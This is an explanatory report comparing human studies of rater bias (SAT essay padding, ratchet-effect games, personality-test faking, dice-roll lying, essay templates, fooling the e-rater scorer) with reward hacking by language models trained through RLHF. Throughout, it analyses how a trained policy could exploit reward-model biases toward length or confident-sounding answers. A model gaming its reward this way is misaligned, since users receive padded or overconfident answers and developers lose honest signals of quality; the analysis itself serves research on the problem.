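# Human adaptation and policy optimization in the exploitation of rater biases

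## What would it mean for human findings to understate the effect?

People who score other people's work respond to more than its quality. Examiners tend to give longer essays higher marks, and a fluent or confident speaker can earn more credit than the content of the talk deserves. Most of the evidence comes from human settings such as exams, job interviews, lectures and courtrooms. Companies that build language models now rely on the same kind of scoring. They ask people which of two answers is better and train the model toward the preferred ones. The claim tested here is that studies of human performers understate how far such a model will exploit whatever its scorers favor beyond quality.

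The *performer* is the person or language model that produces the work, and the *rater* is whoever scores or compares it. A *rater bias* is a systematic tendency to reward a feature by more than it contributes to quality. The errors a tired examiner makes average out over many examiners, but a bias consistently favors the same feature, so a performer who knows of it can exploit it repeatedly.

A *proxy* is a feature or score that correlates with quality in ordinary cases but is not quality itself. Essay length is an example. Developing an argument takes words, so good essays tend to be longer than bad ones, and a hurried examiner can often judge correctly by length. Length becomes a less reliable sign of quality when writers add words just to raise their scores.

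### From ratings to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human ratings to train a language model in three steps. Developers first sample answers from a language model that can already follow instructions and ask raters to compare them. They then train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, to give higher numbers to the answers raters preferred. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model over many rounds to make high-scoring answers more probable. This last step is called *policy optimization* because researchers call the language model being trained a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt.

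The usual recipe for the reward model, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) set out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, assumes that a rater's choice between answers y and y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

In a reward model, equal scores for two answers imply that raters are equally likely to pick either one. Suppose raters instead pick the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time. The reward model can match that pattern only by scoring the longer answer about 0.4 higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The policy will then be trained to maximize a reward that includes the raters' modest preference for length.

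Checking whether raters agree does little to catch this. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), raters who work under the same conditions may have correlated biases, and standard agreement checks don't remove the shared part. The reward model's score is therefore a proxy too. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives verbose, confident-sounding answers as an example of outputs that score well without being more helpful.

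Developers usually limit how far the policy may chase the reward. The training objective subtracts a penalty for leaving the starting model behind:

maximize: average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting policy

The *KL divergence* is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. A policy that dropped the lower-scoring half of its old answers and doubled the probability of the rest would have moved by ln 2, or about 0.7 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). One that kept only the best thousandth would have moved by about 6.9 nats. The constant β sets the optimization pressure, because a larger β lowers the penalty for each nat relative to the reward. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved but not in which direction, so a policy can move the same few nats toward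 longer answers or toward more accurate ones.

### Slope and displacement

How much a performer gains from a rater bias depends on two quantities that studies often merge. The *slope* is how much the rating rises for each unit of a feature, with quality held fixed. The *displacement* is how far the performer moves that feature from its unoptimized level, usually in standard deviations. To a first approximation,

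rating gained from the bias ≈ slope × displacement

The slope depends on the raters and the task, while the displacement depends on traits of the performer, such as how much it knows, how hard it tries and how many attempts it gets. A study of human performers may therefore measure the slope well but provide very little information about a trained model's displacement.

The SAT essay is a good running example. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, added a 25-minute essay in March 2005. Two trained readers each marked the essay from 1 to 6, for a total score of 2 to 12. In *Does Quantity Equal Quality?* (2007), Kobrin, Deng and Shaw examined 2,820 essays from the first three sittings. All three worked for the College Board, which owns the SAT, and were responding to public criticism of the test. Temporary staff counted the words, and the essays averaged 290, with a standard deviation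 of 81.5 and a maximum of 619. Scores averaged 7.1, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Length and score correlated at 0.62, and length alone explained 39 percent of the variance in scores.

Multiplying the correlation by the ratio of the standard deviations (0.62 × 1.7 / 81.5) gives a slope of about 1.3 points per 100 words. Someone who guessed scores from word counts would typically miss by about 1.4 points, compared with 1.7 for someone who gave every essay the average score. If the whole slope were bias, the same raters would give a student about 0.65 extra points for padding an essay by 50 words and about 2.6 for padding it by 200. The relationship may not stay linear for essays longer than any in the sample.

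But the whole slope is not bias. If quality also rises with length, the measured figure adds two things together:

measured slope = bias slope + (points per unit of quality × quality gained per extra word)

Kobrin and colleagues stressed the second term, because a writer needs a certain length to develop a point of view and, under the scoring guide, readers were supposed to reward development. They also noted that one essay of only 220 words scored 11. Their data were correlational, and they acknowledged that they lacked essays on the same topic, with the same examples, that differed only in length.

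One of their results is closer to bias in the strict sense. Some students believed that reaching the second page helped by making an essay look longer. Among essays with the same number of words, those that reached the second page averaged 7.2, compared with 6.5 for those that did not. Large handwriting and wide spacing add nothing to an argument, so it is hard to see what readers were legitimately rewarding, though neatness or some other trait of the writer could explain part of the gap.

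A later study, *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), tried to separate the effect of length from the writer's ability. It analyzed 2,389 professionally scored English essays by German and Swiss upper secondary students. Without controlling for proficiency, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with an increase of 0.59 standard deviations in score. This fell to 0.41 after controlling for proficiency, measured by grades, reading and listening tests, and the students' views of their own writing. If the same proportional reduction applied to the SAT, the slope would fall from 1.3 points per 100 words to about 0.9. This estimate is rough because the proficiency measure was incomplete and a proficient writer can still write an essay with little substance.

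The same researchers found the opposite in an experiment. They had 84 trainee teachers score essays of three lengths at each of three quality levels, using professional scores to define quality. The trainees scored the short essays highest, at 3.11 on average against 2.70 for the long ones, and the gap was widest among weak essays. Either the trainees were biased against length, or the professionals were biased toward it and had scored the long essays too high. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that a slope measured on one group of raters may differ for another group, even in sign.

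A slope measured on one task also may not hold for another. Perelman reported in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that length predicts 40 to 60 percent of the variance in scores on 25-minute essays, about 20 percent when students have an hour, and 10 percent or less when they have 72 hours. With length as the only predictor, the slope in standard deviations is the square root of each share, which is roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for 25 minutes, 0.45 for an hour, and 0.3 or less for 72 hours.

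Les Perelman, a director of undergraduate writing at MIT, had started the public argument about the SAT essay with a much stronger claim. He said that someone who graded by length without reading would be "right over 90 percent of the time", as Winerip reported in *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors* (2005). In spring 2005 he counted the words in all 54 graded samples that the College Board had made public (15 from a book for schools, 23 from its website and 16 that it used to train graders). The shortest samples, typically 100 words, got a 1, and the longest, about 400 words, got a 6.

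Doubling that to match the two-reader scale gives 10 points over 300 words, or about 3.3 points per 100, compared with 1.3 in the larger study. Selection is the most likely reason for the difference. The College Board published its samples to illustrate the grades, so they presumably included more clear cases, and more very low and very high scores, than an ordinary set of scripts. Both would inflate the apparent link with length. A hit rate of 90 percent is also a different statistic from a share of variance, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the 39 percent. Perelman was right that length and score moved together, but the link was much weaker in the ordinary essays than in the samples.

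Neither count measures displacement. The standard deviation of 81.5 words describes how students differed from one another, and it could arise without any student changing how much they wrote. Some students did try to write more. Emily Rackleff, a high school junior in Oregon, told Salon (2005) that her group heard about Perelman's finding on the way to the May test and "all tried to write as much as possible." The College Board sample includes essays from the May sitting, but the published average pools all three sittings. The number of words such students added and the number of points they gained as a result are unknown.

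### The claim and its three possible answers

The claim that human findings understate the effect comes from a broader argument about machine learning. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2019 that it is already easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly than goals they can't, and that machine learning will widen this gap by trying a huge number of strategies. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many appeals and keep what works, but can't use the same trial and error to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her. Christiano was writing about the direction of whole societies, so applying his argument to rater bias extends it, but the extension is natural because ratings are quick to collect and a reward model can supply millions more.

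On this view, human findings are a lower bound on the effect in models. The slope stays the same because the ratings still come from people with the usual biases. The displacement grows because an optimizer tries far more variations than any student and keeps whatever scores well, whereas people often learn of a bias late and exploit it only partly. The argument requires both parts, because a model that moves twice as far along a slope half as steep gains no more than the students did.

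The human figures could also be **about right**. Raters may stop rewarding a feature once it becomes conspicuous, which would cap the gain for people and models alike, and some people may already push as far as their raters will let them. The KL penalty also limits how far a policy moves from its starting model, and developers can step in when outputs look wrong. George Dantzig, who invented a standard method of linear optimization, once had a computer plan his diet. The solution included 500 gallons of vinegar, so he took vinegar off the list of foods. Whether developers can correct an exploited rater bias in the same way depends largely on how easy it is to spot. An answer that is 20 percent too long does not look absurd, especially to the raters whose preference for length produced it.

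Or it **depends on the finding**, with some human results too low, some fair and some too high. The mathematics of training leaves room for this. Under weak optimization pressure, Shapira and colleagues show, the average change in any feature is approximately

change in feature ≈ β × Cov(feature, reward)

where the covariance runs over the starting policy's own answers. Reward that rises with a feature pushes the policy toward it, but only as far as the pressure and the existing variation allow. Take a habit that is either present or absent in an answer. The covariance is then p(1 − p) times the average difference in reward, where p is how often the starting policy shows the habit. For the same reward difference, a habit present in half of all answers moves about 25 times as much as one present in 1 percent of them. The formula covers only the start of the movement, and under stronger pressure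 a few rare answers with extreme rewards can dominate and even reverse its direction.

A training run by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, shows how hard it is to predict displacement for a particular feature. They trained a small Llama model against a reward model with no correction for length, and the Llama model's expressed confidence stayed at its starting level. When they added a penalty for long answers, the answers got shorter as intended, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. They also point out that a reward's measured reliance on a feature is specific to the answers used to measure it. The optimized policy produces different answers, and the reward's reliance on the feature may be different for those.

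What a human study can understate therefore depends on what it measured. The trainee teachers scored finished essays that nobody had altered to please them, so their results measure the slope but not the displacement. A study of coached students would measure the product of the two. That product could be too low for a trained model because the students changed their writing only a little, or too high because the model's raters gave the feature less weight.

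## How quickly and how fully do people exploit what their raters reward?

Emily Rackleff and the students with her acted on the news about essay length the same day they heard it, but Perelman had already done the counting for them. Performers usually have to infer from their own results what a rater rewards, then decide how far to exploit it. A study of human performers measures the displacement that remains after both steps.

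### Learning to outplay a planner

Economists have used a game about central planning to watch people take the first step. In a planned economy, a ministry sets each factory a production target and raises it if the factory does well. A manager who runs the factory at full capacity gets a bonus this year but a harder target next year, so the manager may do better by holding output down. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Like a rater who relies on a proxy, the planner treats output as a sign of capacity, and a manager who understands this can choose the output that leads to the easiest target.

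In *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) had Chinese students and managers from the Chinese textile industry play a version of this game for money. Participants played 36 games, switching between the roles of firm and planner after every six, according to the description in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations* (Fréchette, 2014). The firm chose an output level, and the planner, who could not see whether the firm had high or low productivity, then gave it an easy or a tough contract. A high-productivity firm revealed its type if it produced the amount natural to that type, but the planner could not identify it if it produced no more than a low-productivity firm. Economists call this imitation *pooling*, and the game had pooling equilibria at output levels one, two and three.

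In the early games most firms ignored how the planner would respond and chose the output that would have suited them if the planner had already known their type. Yet planners gave easier contracts to firms that produced at levels one to three than to firms that produced more. With experience more high-productivity firms held back, and play moved toward level two. Cooper and colleagues write that this happened "only gradually, and incompletely", and a sizable share of high-productivity firms still revealed their type in the last 12 games. By then every participant had already played 12 games as the planner, so even practice in the rater's role had not taught some of them to hold back.

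Higher pay made students learn faster and play more strategically at first, but by the end the better-paid and lower-paid groups behaved alike. Some sessions paid five times as much as the others, which raised expected earnings under pooling at level two from 30 yuan to 150, at a time when an associate professor earned 1,200 yuan a month.

Some sessions described the game in neutral terms, and others described it in terms of firms, productivity and contracts. The realistic wording led managers to play more strategically in the later games but made almost no difference to students. The managers had faced real planners, and they apparently knew the trick from work but did not recognize an abstract version of it.

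Other experiments on the ratchet effect found both slower and faster learning. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) describes an earlier one by Chaudhuri in which most participants naively revealed their type in the first of two periods. The principals, who played the planner's part, often failed to use this information, so the naive participants lost less than they might have. Charness and colleagues then simplified the game, giving each side only two choices and calling the players firms and workers. Many talented workers now held back, at least when neither side could switch partners, which the researchers attribute largely to the simple design. People also learn from one another. Depew found, in an experiment with real work, that the ratchet effect returned once the workers could communicate.

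Factory workers understood this long before economists modeled it. Charness and colleagues quote an employee at an American tire plant who talked to the sociologist Stanley Mathewson around 1930. Pieceworkers in one department had raised their earnings to $12 a day, and the company immediately cut the rate. From then on they were careful not to earn more than $7 a day. A single cut was enough to change their behavior because everyone in the department could see what had caused it.

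### Ten months in a warehouse

An experiment in a large modern warehouse gave a very different result. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, persuaded a company to randomize the bonus scheme for 1,294 new hires. The bonus depended on a worker's speed relative to a target rate. In the treatment group, the company used workers' current speed to set their later targets, so working fast now would make later bonuses harder to earn.

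The economists fitted a model of fully rational workers to the company's data, and it predicted that the treatment group would slow down by at least 5.5 percent. The group slowed down by 0.1 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. Workers who had the most time to learn, or the strongest reason to slow down, did so by about 0.5 percent. A second experiment, with 1,447 workers over ten months, found a slowdown of 1.0 percent, and its slight increase over that time was statistically insignificant.

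Fear of dismissal might explain the result, because a slow new hire could lose the job. Indifference to money can't, since the workers' effort rose by 12.5 percent when the company first moved from a plain hourly wage to bonuses with fixed targets. Laziness can't either, since the profitable response was to work less hard.

The researchers tested that last explanation by giving warehouse workers an online task with no job at risk. The workers still responded little when the scheme was as complicated as the company's. They came very close to the optimum when the researchers removed three complications: a description that gave target rates and left the money implicit, the effect of today's speed on the value of tomorrow's effort, and random noise in the scheme. When the researchers asked what the best strategy would be, only 19 percent of workers with the complicated scheme mentioned the effect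 of speed on later targets, compared with 44 percent of those with the simple one. Workers who noticed this effect online had also slowed down more in the warehouse.

Workers in this case therefore held back mostly because they did not understand the incentive, and ten months of paychecks did little to change that. Abeler and colleagues also estimate that behavior is far from proportional to understanding. A worker who overlooks even a small part of the incentive may behave very differently from one who sees all of it. If the same is true of rater biases, a half-informed performer may show much less than half the displacement of a fully informed one.

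### Wrong theories of the rater

People who don't know what a rater rewards usually act on a theory about it rather than at random, and that theory can lead them to change a feature in the wrong direction.

Job applicants don't always use the simplest way to get a high score on a personality test. Most such tests ask applicants how far they agree with statements about themselves. For a desirable trait such as conscientiousness, the scorer averages the answers, after reversing the items on which agreement counts against the trait. Applicants therefore score highest by picking the most favorable extreme every time. But many of the applicants König, Merz and Trauffer interviewed for a 2012 study had more elaborate strategies. Some thought an employer might prefer answers in the middle of the scale, because extreme ones could look obstinate. Others believed that the test checked whether they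 answered consistently. In *What if applicants knew how personality tests are scored?*, König and Jansen (2017) point out that applicants who believe this will hesitate to exaggerate on an item if they have answered a similar one honestly. Some applicants also greatly admired the skill of the psychologists who write the tests, which may have led them to expect a cleverer scoring rule than the real one.

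Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) found a related mistake, which they called the *presenter's paradox*. People who present something for evaluation tend to add mildly favorable details to strong ones, as if every favorable detail raised the total. Evaluators come closer to averaging the details, so the weaker ones lower the overall rating.

Professional experience can make a wrong theory harder to drop. Fréchette recounts a 1985 study by Burns in which nine wool buyers and nine economics students bid in auctions of identical goods. Prices fell sharply during every session, so it paid to wait. Seven of the nine buyers said afterward that they hadn't noticed the fall. In the wool trade, lots differ in quality and a lower price usually means worse wool, so the buyers were used to disregarding price changes within a day. The students made much more money. The two groups had different incentives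 (coursework for the students, the title of best trader for the buyers), so the size of the gap means little, but the buyers' account suggests that their experience misled them. Fréchette also reviewed 13 studies that compared professionals with students. In nine, the two groups responded in much the same way. Where they differed, the professionals were more often further from the theoretical optimum than closer to it.

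Years of experience are a poor measure of how fully someone exploits raters' biases. A lecturer or advocate with twenty years of practice may have settled on a style that once worked without ever finding the features that raters reward most.

### Telling people how the score works

König and Jansen tested whether ignorance of the scoring is all that keeps people from exploiting a test fully. Their participants were 187 Swiss management assistants who were taking a course on job selection. They read an advertisement for an invented job that called for all five traits in a standard personality test, took the test as if they were applying, and took it again honestly half an hour later. Everyone read that "strongly agree" is the best answer for a desirable trait. A random half also read that the scorer simply averages the answers, while the other half read two paragraphs about other kinds of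 tests.

This small addition raised scores. On conscientiousness, the informed group averaged 4.53 on the five-point scale and the uninformed group 4.33, a difference of about half a standard deviation. According to the researchers, earlier studies found similar gains from training, video coaching or a self-help book. The table gives the averages from the test that participants took as applicants. The fourth column, calculated from those averages, gives the difference between the groups as a share of the uninformed group's distance from a perfect 5.

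| Trait | Average, not informed | Average, informed | Share of the distance to 5 closed | Perfect scores, not informed | Perfect scores, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 4.33 | 4.53 | 30% | 2.1% | 12.9% |
| Emotional stability | 4.04 | 4.19 | 16% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.96 | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Agreeableness | 3.85 | 3.98 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Openness | 3.43 | 3.50 | 4% | 0% | 0% |

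The difference on openness could easily be chance, and the difference on emotional stability is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for participants' honest answers. Even on conscientiousness, the difference was small in absolute terms. Each trait has 12 items, so changing one answer from the midpoint to the favorable extreme raises the average by 0.17. The effect of the information was little more than one such change per person. The informed group's average was still 1.3 standard deviations below the maximum on conscientiousness and 3.4 below it on openness.

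Part of the shortfall may be specific to this experiment. The participants were only imagining a job, and their one material incentive was a prize of 50 Swiss francs for the best 5 percent, an average of about 2.50 francs per participant. The control group already knew the best answer to a single item, so the comparison shows only the effect of a little extra knowledge. König and Jansen add that some participants may not have seen which end of an item was favorable, that Swiss applicants seem to exaggerate less than others, and that some people think faking is wrong.

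A minority also went much further than the average. Twelve of the 93 informed participants got a perfect score on conscientiousness, compared with two of the 94 others. An employer who hired the top five of the informed group on that trait would have hired only people with perfect scores. The people whom raters select can therefore be displaced much further than their group's average.

### Applicants with a real job at stake

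Real applicants have more to gain, and many inflate their answers. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) combined 33 studies that compared applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 higher on extraversion. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a gap of 0.45 puts the average applicant above about 67 percent of non-applicants.

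The pattern depended on the job. For sales and some other positions, the order of the traits changed substantially, and Birkeland and colleagues conclude that applicants exaggerate the traits they consider relevant to the work. Applicants evidently know, at least roughly, what the employer wants.

Job applicants may really be more conscientious than other people, so comparing the two groups' personality test scores can't prove that anyone exaggerated. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) combined 20 studies in which the same people took a test once as applicants and once with little at stake. Scores were moderately higher when a job depended on them, so a real difference in character can't account for the whole gap between applicants and others. The difference between the two sittings was larger in studies that gave the high-stakes test first.

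Experiments that tell people to fake their answers should show how much they can fake. Viswesvaran and Ones (1999) estimated the effect of such instructions at about 0.5 standard deviations when different people gave the honest and the faked answers, and about 0.7 when the same people gave both. Birkeland and colleagues found smaller differences among real applicants, which suggests that applicants fake less than they could. How much less is uncertain, because later meta-analyses of applicants by Hooper (2007) and Salgado (2016) found average differences of 0.53 and 0.70, about the same as for instructed faking.

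People told to fake their answers still shifted their scores by well under one standard deviation on average, even though the instruction removed the moral objection and the risk of being caught. In the Swiss experiment, a perfect score on conscientiousness was 1.6 standard deviations above the uninformed group's average. Neither permission to fake nor knowledge of the scoring was enough to bring people to the maximum score. An experiment that gave the same people both, with a large sum of money at stake, would show how much they still hold back.

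### Lying when nobody can check

In many countries, economists have used a task in which a participant rolls a die in private, reports the result and receives that amount of money. Almost every participant knows which report pays the most. The researcher cannot tell whether any one person lied, but can tell how much a group lied because honest results follow a known distribution.

In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 429 such experiments from 90 papers, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. They put all the reports on a scale where 0 is the average if everyone is honest and 1 is the average if everyone claims the highest payoff. The average report was 0.234. On a six-sided die, that corresponds to a mean of about 4.1, compared with 3.5 for honest reports and 6 for people who lie whenever it pays. Participants gave up about three quarters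 of what they could have gained by lying, and about half even in the countries with the most lying.

The average report did not rise with the potential gain from lying or with practice. The most a participant could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50 across the experiments, and some experiments had people report up to 60 times. People went further with experience in Cooper's planning game because they had something to learn, whereas participants in these experiments understood the task from the start and immediately settled on how much to take.

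When participants reported a long series of coin flips, fewer than 1 in 20 claimed the winning side every time, and most of the others reported it only a little more often than chance would predict. The average of 0.234 therefore doesn't seem to come from 23 percent of people who always lie to the maximum and 77 percent who never lie. In the dice experiments, people also reported the second-highest number, five, more than one time in six, so some of them lied but not as profitably as they could have. Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments to separate the possible motives and concluded that the two most important are wanting to be honest and wanting to be seen as honest. The second would explain why some people claim a five, since a six looks more suspicious even when nobody can check.

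### Why people hold back, and whether a policy would

These experiments suggest that ignorance, effort, honesty and fear of exposure limit how far people exploit rater biases. These four factors apply to a language model in training to very different degrees.

The warehouse workers didn't know to slow down, and the applicants didn't know to choose extreme answers. A policy doesn't need to know what its raters reward, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Suppose a policy mostly gives cautious answers near the middle of the scale, but the reward model scores extreme answers higher. If the policy occasionally gives an extreme answer, training will make such answers more common, whether or not the policy represents why they score well. But training can't reinforce an answer that the policy never gives, so a policy can also fail to exploit a bias when doing so requires answers outside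 its usual range.

Effort matters little in these experiments, because marking "strongly agree" takes no more work than marking the midpoint, and neither does reporting a six instead of a two. Effort matters more for essays, because a student has only 25 minutes and writing by hand is tiring. A language model does not get tired, and writing more does not lower its reward unless the developers penalize length.

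Honesty is harder to compare between people and models. A model trained on human writing and examples of good answers may begin policy optimization with honest habits, and the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from them. The penalty resembles the discomfort of lying, which a person weighs against the money a lie would bring.

People and trained policies respond differently to higher stakes, however. In the training objective, multiplying every reward by five has the same effect as multiplying β, the optimization pressure, by five. While the pressure is weak, this moves each feature about five times as far, unless the developers rescale the rewards to compensate. People in the dice experiments lied about as much for $50 as for small change, as if they were following a personal rule about how much dishonesty is acceptable. By contrast, a large enough reward will outweigh the KL penalty.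 The penalty also protects the starting model's bad habits as much as its honest ones.

People fear exposure even where it is impossible, as the reluctance to report a six suggests. A student who gets away with padding may still worry about what a teacher would think. Exposure affects a policy only by lowering its score. If raters notice padding and mark it down, the reward model can learn to do the same, and the gain from padding shrinks or disappears. If they don't notice, the risk of exposure does not restrain the policy.

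Effort and the fear of being found out are therefore the restraints that a policy most clearly lacks. Most of the ignorance that slows people down does not affect it either, while its honesty depends on its starting point and on how strongly the developers penalize departures from it. This supports the view that human studies understate displacement, but none of these experiments compared a person and a policy on the same task, so they cannot reliably show by how much.

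### From self-reports to judged work

In these tasks, the applicants and the dice rollers reported on themselves, and the planners and the warehouse company set targets. Nobody judged the quality of a piece of work, as raters do when they grade an essay or compare two answers, so the results apply to rater bias only by analogy, and the analogy fits some features better than others.

Honesty should restrain people much less from adding a paragraph to an essay than from reporting a six after rolling a two, because only the false report is a lie. Rackleff showed no embarrassment when she told a reporter about lengthening an essay. The dice experiments therefore probably overstate how much human writers hold back on length. They are a closer match for expressed confidence, because a speaker who claims to be certain while privately in doubt is misreporting something that only the speaker can observe,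 like the number on a hidden die. If people forgo most of the available gains anywhere in judged work, they probably do so with confidence and similar claims about themselves.

These results could understate or overstate how quickly people learn to exploit rater biases. To exploit the ratchet effect, people have to think at least two moves ahead and deliberately do less than they can, whereas to exploit a preference for long essays, they only have to write more. A bias of that kind should be easier to discover, just as the simpler ratchet games were easier to learn. But participants in the planning game saw the result of every choice and could try again 36 times. A student who sits an exam once or twice receives a single number for the whole essay and can't tell which feature earned it, and a rejected applicant may never learn the score.

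The fraction of gains that people give up is the figure least likely to transfer to essays or chatbot answers. It makes sense for a die or a five-point scale because both have a highest possible value. An essay or answer can always be longer, but at some point extra length will begin to lower its score. We can't tell what share of the available gain a writer has taken without knowing where that point is, and for most rater biases, the studies of human performers stop well before it.

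## When do people exploit a bias to the full?

The warehouse workers and job applicants mostly had to work out the incentive alone. In ordinary life, people also buy advice, copy those who did well and lose out to rivals who exploit the bias more. Even if each person adapts slowly, a population with coaches and imitators may exploit a rater bias almost completely. If so, trained models should be compared with the best-coached candidates rather than the average student, and the gap between people and models could be small.

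### Coaching for the SAT essay

In *The Story Behind the SAT Overhaul* (2014), the journalist Todd Balf reports that Perelman coached 16 students who were retaking the SAT after receiving mediocre essay scores. He told them that details mattered but accuracy didn't. He also told them to use words like "plethora" and "myriad", and to include two or three quotations chosen in advance from figures such as Franklin Roosevelt, whether or not they fit the question. By Perelman's account, 15 of the 16 then scored above the 90th percentile.

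The jump is too large to be explained by the fact that people with disappointing scores tend to do better the next time. Of 16 randomly chosen test takers, one or two would be expected to score above the 90th percentile. Even if each student had a 50 percent chance of doing so, 15 or more would succeed only about once in 4,000 tries. But Perelman had no uncoached group for comparison, and his students may have been more able or motivated than most. Some of his advice may also have improved the essays, since concrete detail helps to develop an argument.

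On the College Board's figures for the first three sittings, the 90th percentile lies at roughly 9.3 points out of 12, so a student above it had at least 10. One who started near the average of 7 gained about three points. At the measured slope of 1.3 points per 100 words, length alone would have required some 230 extra words, on top of an average of 290. The students more likely moved several features at once:

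rating gained ≈ sum over features of (slope × displacement)

If five features each raise a rating by the same amount per standard deviation and don't interfere with one another, moving each by half a standard deviation gains as much as moving one by 2.5 standard deviations. A coach can teach people to do this in an afternoon, but an experiment that varies only length, or only confidence, misses it.

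The readers' working conditions helped students exploit the bias. Anne Ruggles Gere, who directed a writing center at the University of Michigan, told Malady in *The SAT writing test teaches students how not to write* that readers who needed more than about three minutes per essay lost the job. Perelman said that they earned a bonus for reading 30 essays an hour. Readers don't check facts at that speed, so Perelman advised students to invent a personal experience rather than spend time remembering one. A tutor who took the test described in Applerouth's *In Praise of Folly* making his errors steadily more blatant to see when readers would object. He got a perfect score for an essay that claimed Picasso's *Guernica* depicted a Belgian civil war of 1847.

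To qualify, readers also had to satisfy a proxy by giving a set of sample essays scores close to those already assigned. One applicant explained in the Los Angeles Times' *How I Gamed the SAT* that 5 was the safe choice for an essay that seemed worth a 4 or a 5, because it would still be "adjacent" if the right answer was 6. Readers selected this way have a reason to reproduce the other readers' biases.

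Much of this was common knowledge among tutors. Balf describes a $4.5-billion-a-year test-preparation industry in which, according to Perelman, tutors commonly had students memorize an all-purpose essay with a personal anecdote and a few historical references. Florence Nightingale was a favorite, and a coach from Rochester, New York, had told Salon in 2005 that Nightingale would fit any question. But even paid experts disagreed about what the readers wanted. Kaplan, the largest company in the business, said that it did not teach such tricks, and its director of SAT programs considered showy vocabulary an unnecessary risk.

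### Templates and the detectors that chase them

A memorized essay is of little use if the exam draws from a large pool of questions, so test takers use *templates*, fixed texts with gaps for the topic. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, studied templates in the Pearson Test of English, which people take to qualify for jobs, university places and residency. One template they found online opens with "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by a blank. It contains the advanced vocabulary, varied sentences and linking phrases that automated scoring associates with good writing. Forums, influencers and test-preparation companies distribute such templates, and anyone can find them by searching.

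The Pearson researchers built a detector that compares each essay with a list of known templates and measures how much of the text is the test taker's own. They set it cautiously to avoid flagging honest writers. On 106 test essays, it caught 32 of the 55 that experts had labeled as heavily templated and wrongly flagged none. Some of the essays it missed used templates that were not on the list.

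After Pearson put the first version into use, the share of essays it caught declined steadily. Test takers had switched to new templates, and influencers were telling their followers that the algorithm had changed. Detections spiked after each update and then declined again. Pearson has withheld the dates and percentages, so the exact speed of the adaptation is unknown, but several such cycles took place within months, much faster than the warehouse workers adapted. The test takers could adapt by finding a newer video, without understanding the scoring.

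Some of the adaptation was toward better work. Online advice increasingly warned that a template alone would not earn a high score, and that test takers had to address the question and fill the template's gaps with correct writing. When a scorer stops rewarding a feature that takes little effort to produce, the same network of coaches can spread more honest advice just as fast.

Human raters were slow to notice templates too. Samant and colleagues found that a rater who sees a template for the first time usually gives the test taker the benefit of the doubt, and recognizes it only after reading nearly identical language several times. A template can therefore become easier to detect as more test takers use it. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Perelman recalls a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College whose writers had all used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in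 the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The readers spotted the coaching immediately, though a rater who saw only one of those essays would probably have missed it.

### Experts and a generator against a machine scorer

The most thorough exploitation on record targeted a computer program called e-rater. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) developed it to score essays, including those in the GRE, an exam for admission to American graduate schools. Its developers take a large set of essays that people have scored, measure features such as word rarity and length, and choose the weights that best reproduce the human scores. This makes e-rater an early analogue of the reward model.

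For *Stumping e-rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited experts to trick e-rater. The 27 participants included linguistics professors, students and ETS's own specialists in writing assessment. They received a description of how e-rater worked, down to particular cue words it looked for. For each question, they were to write one essay that would score higher than it deserved and one that would score lower. Two trained readers, who did not know what the writers intended, also scored the essays, and their average served as the deserved score.

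Twenty-six of the 30 essays meant to score too high did so. Eight exceeded the human score by two points or more on a six-point scale, twelve by 1 to 1.5 points and six by half a point. Half a point could easily be noise, so a more cautious count is 20 out of 30. The experts did much worse with the essays meant to score too low, succeeding with only 10 of 24. Stuffing a bad essay with the right features is presumably easier than writing a good one without them.

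The human readers were much harder to confuse. Their scores for the 63 essays correlated at 0.82 with each other but only at about 0.4 with e-rater's. The most effective trick was repeating the same paragraphs several times, which any attentive person would notice. Powers and colleagues report that later versions of e-rater flag repetitive essays and send them to human raters.

These experts knew far more about e-rater than any ordinary student does, but only about a quarter of their attempts gained two points or more. They worked from a written description, and their task was to predict e-rater's response, not to revise an essay until the score stopped rising.

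Perelman removed both the effort of writing and the need to make sense. In 2014 he and three undergraduates, meeting once a week for four weeks, built the BABEL generator, which turns one to three keywords into an essay of fluent nonsense. A typical sentence is "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman then submitted 38 of its essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE. All scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got the top score. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the limit of 1,000. He had reached that length by shuffling together the paragraphs of two essays on the same keywords.

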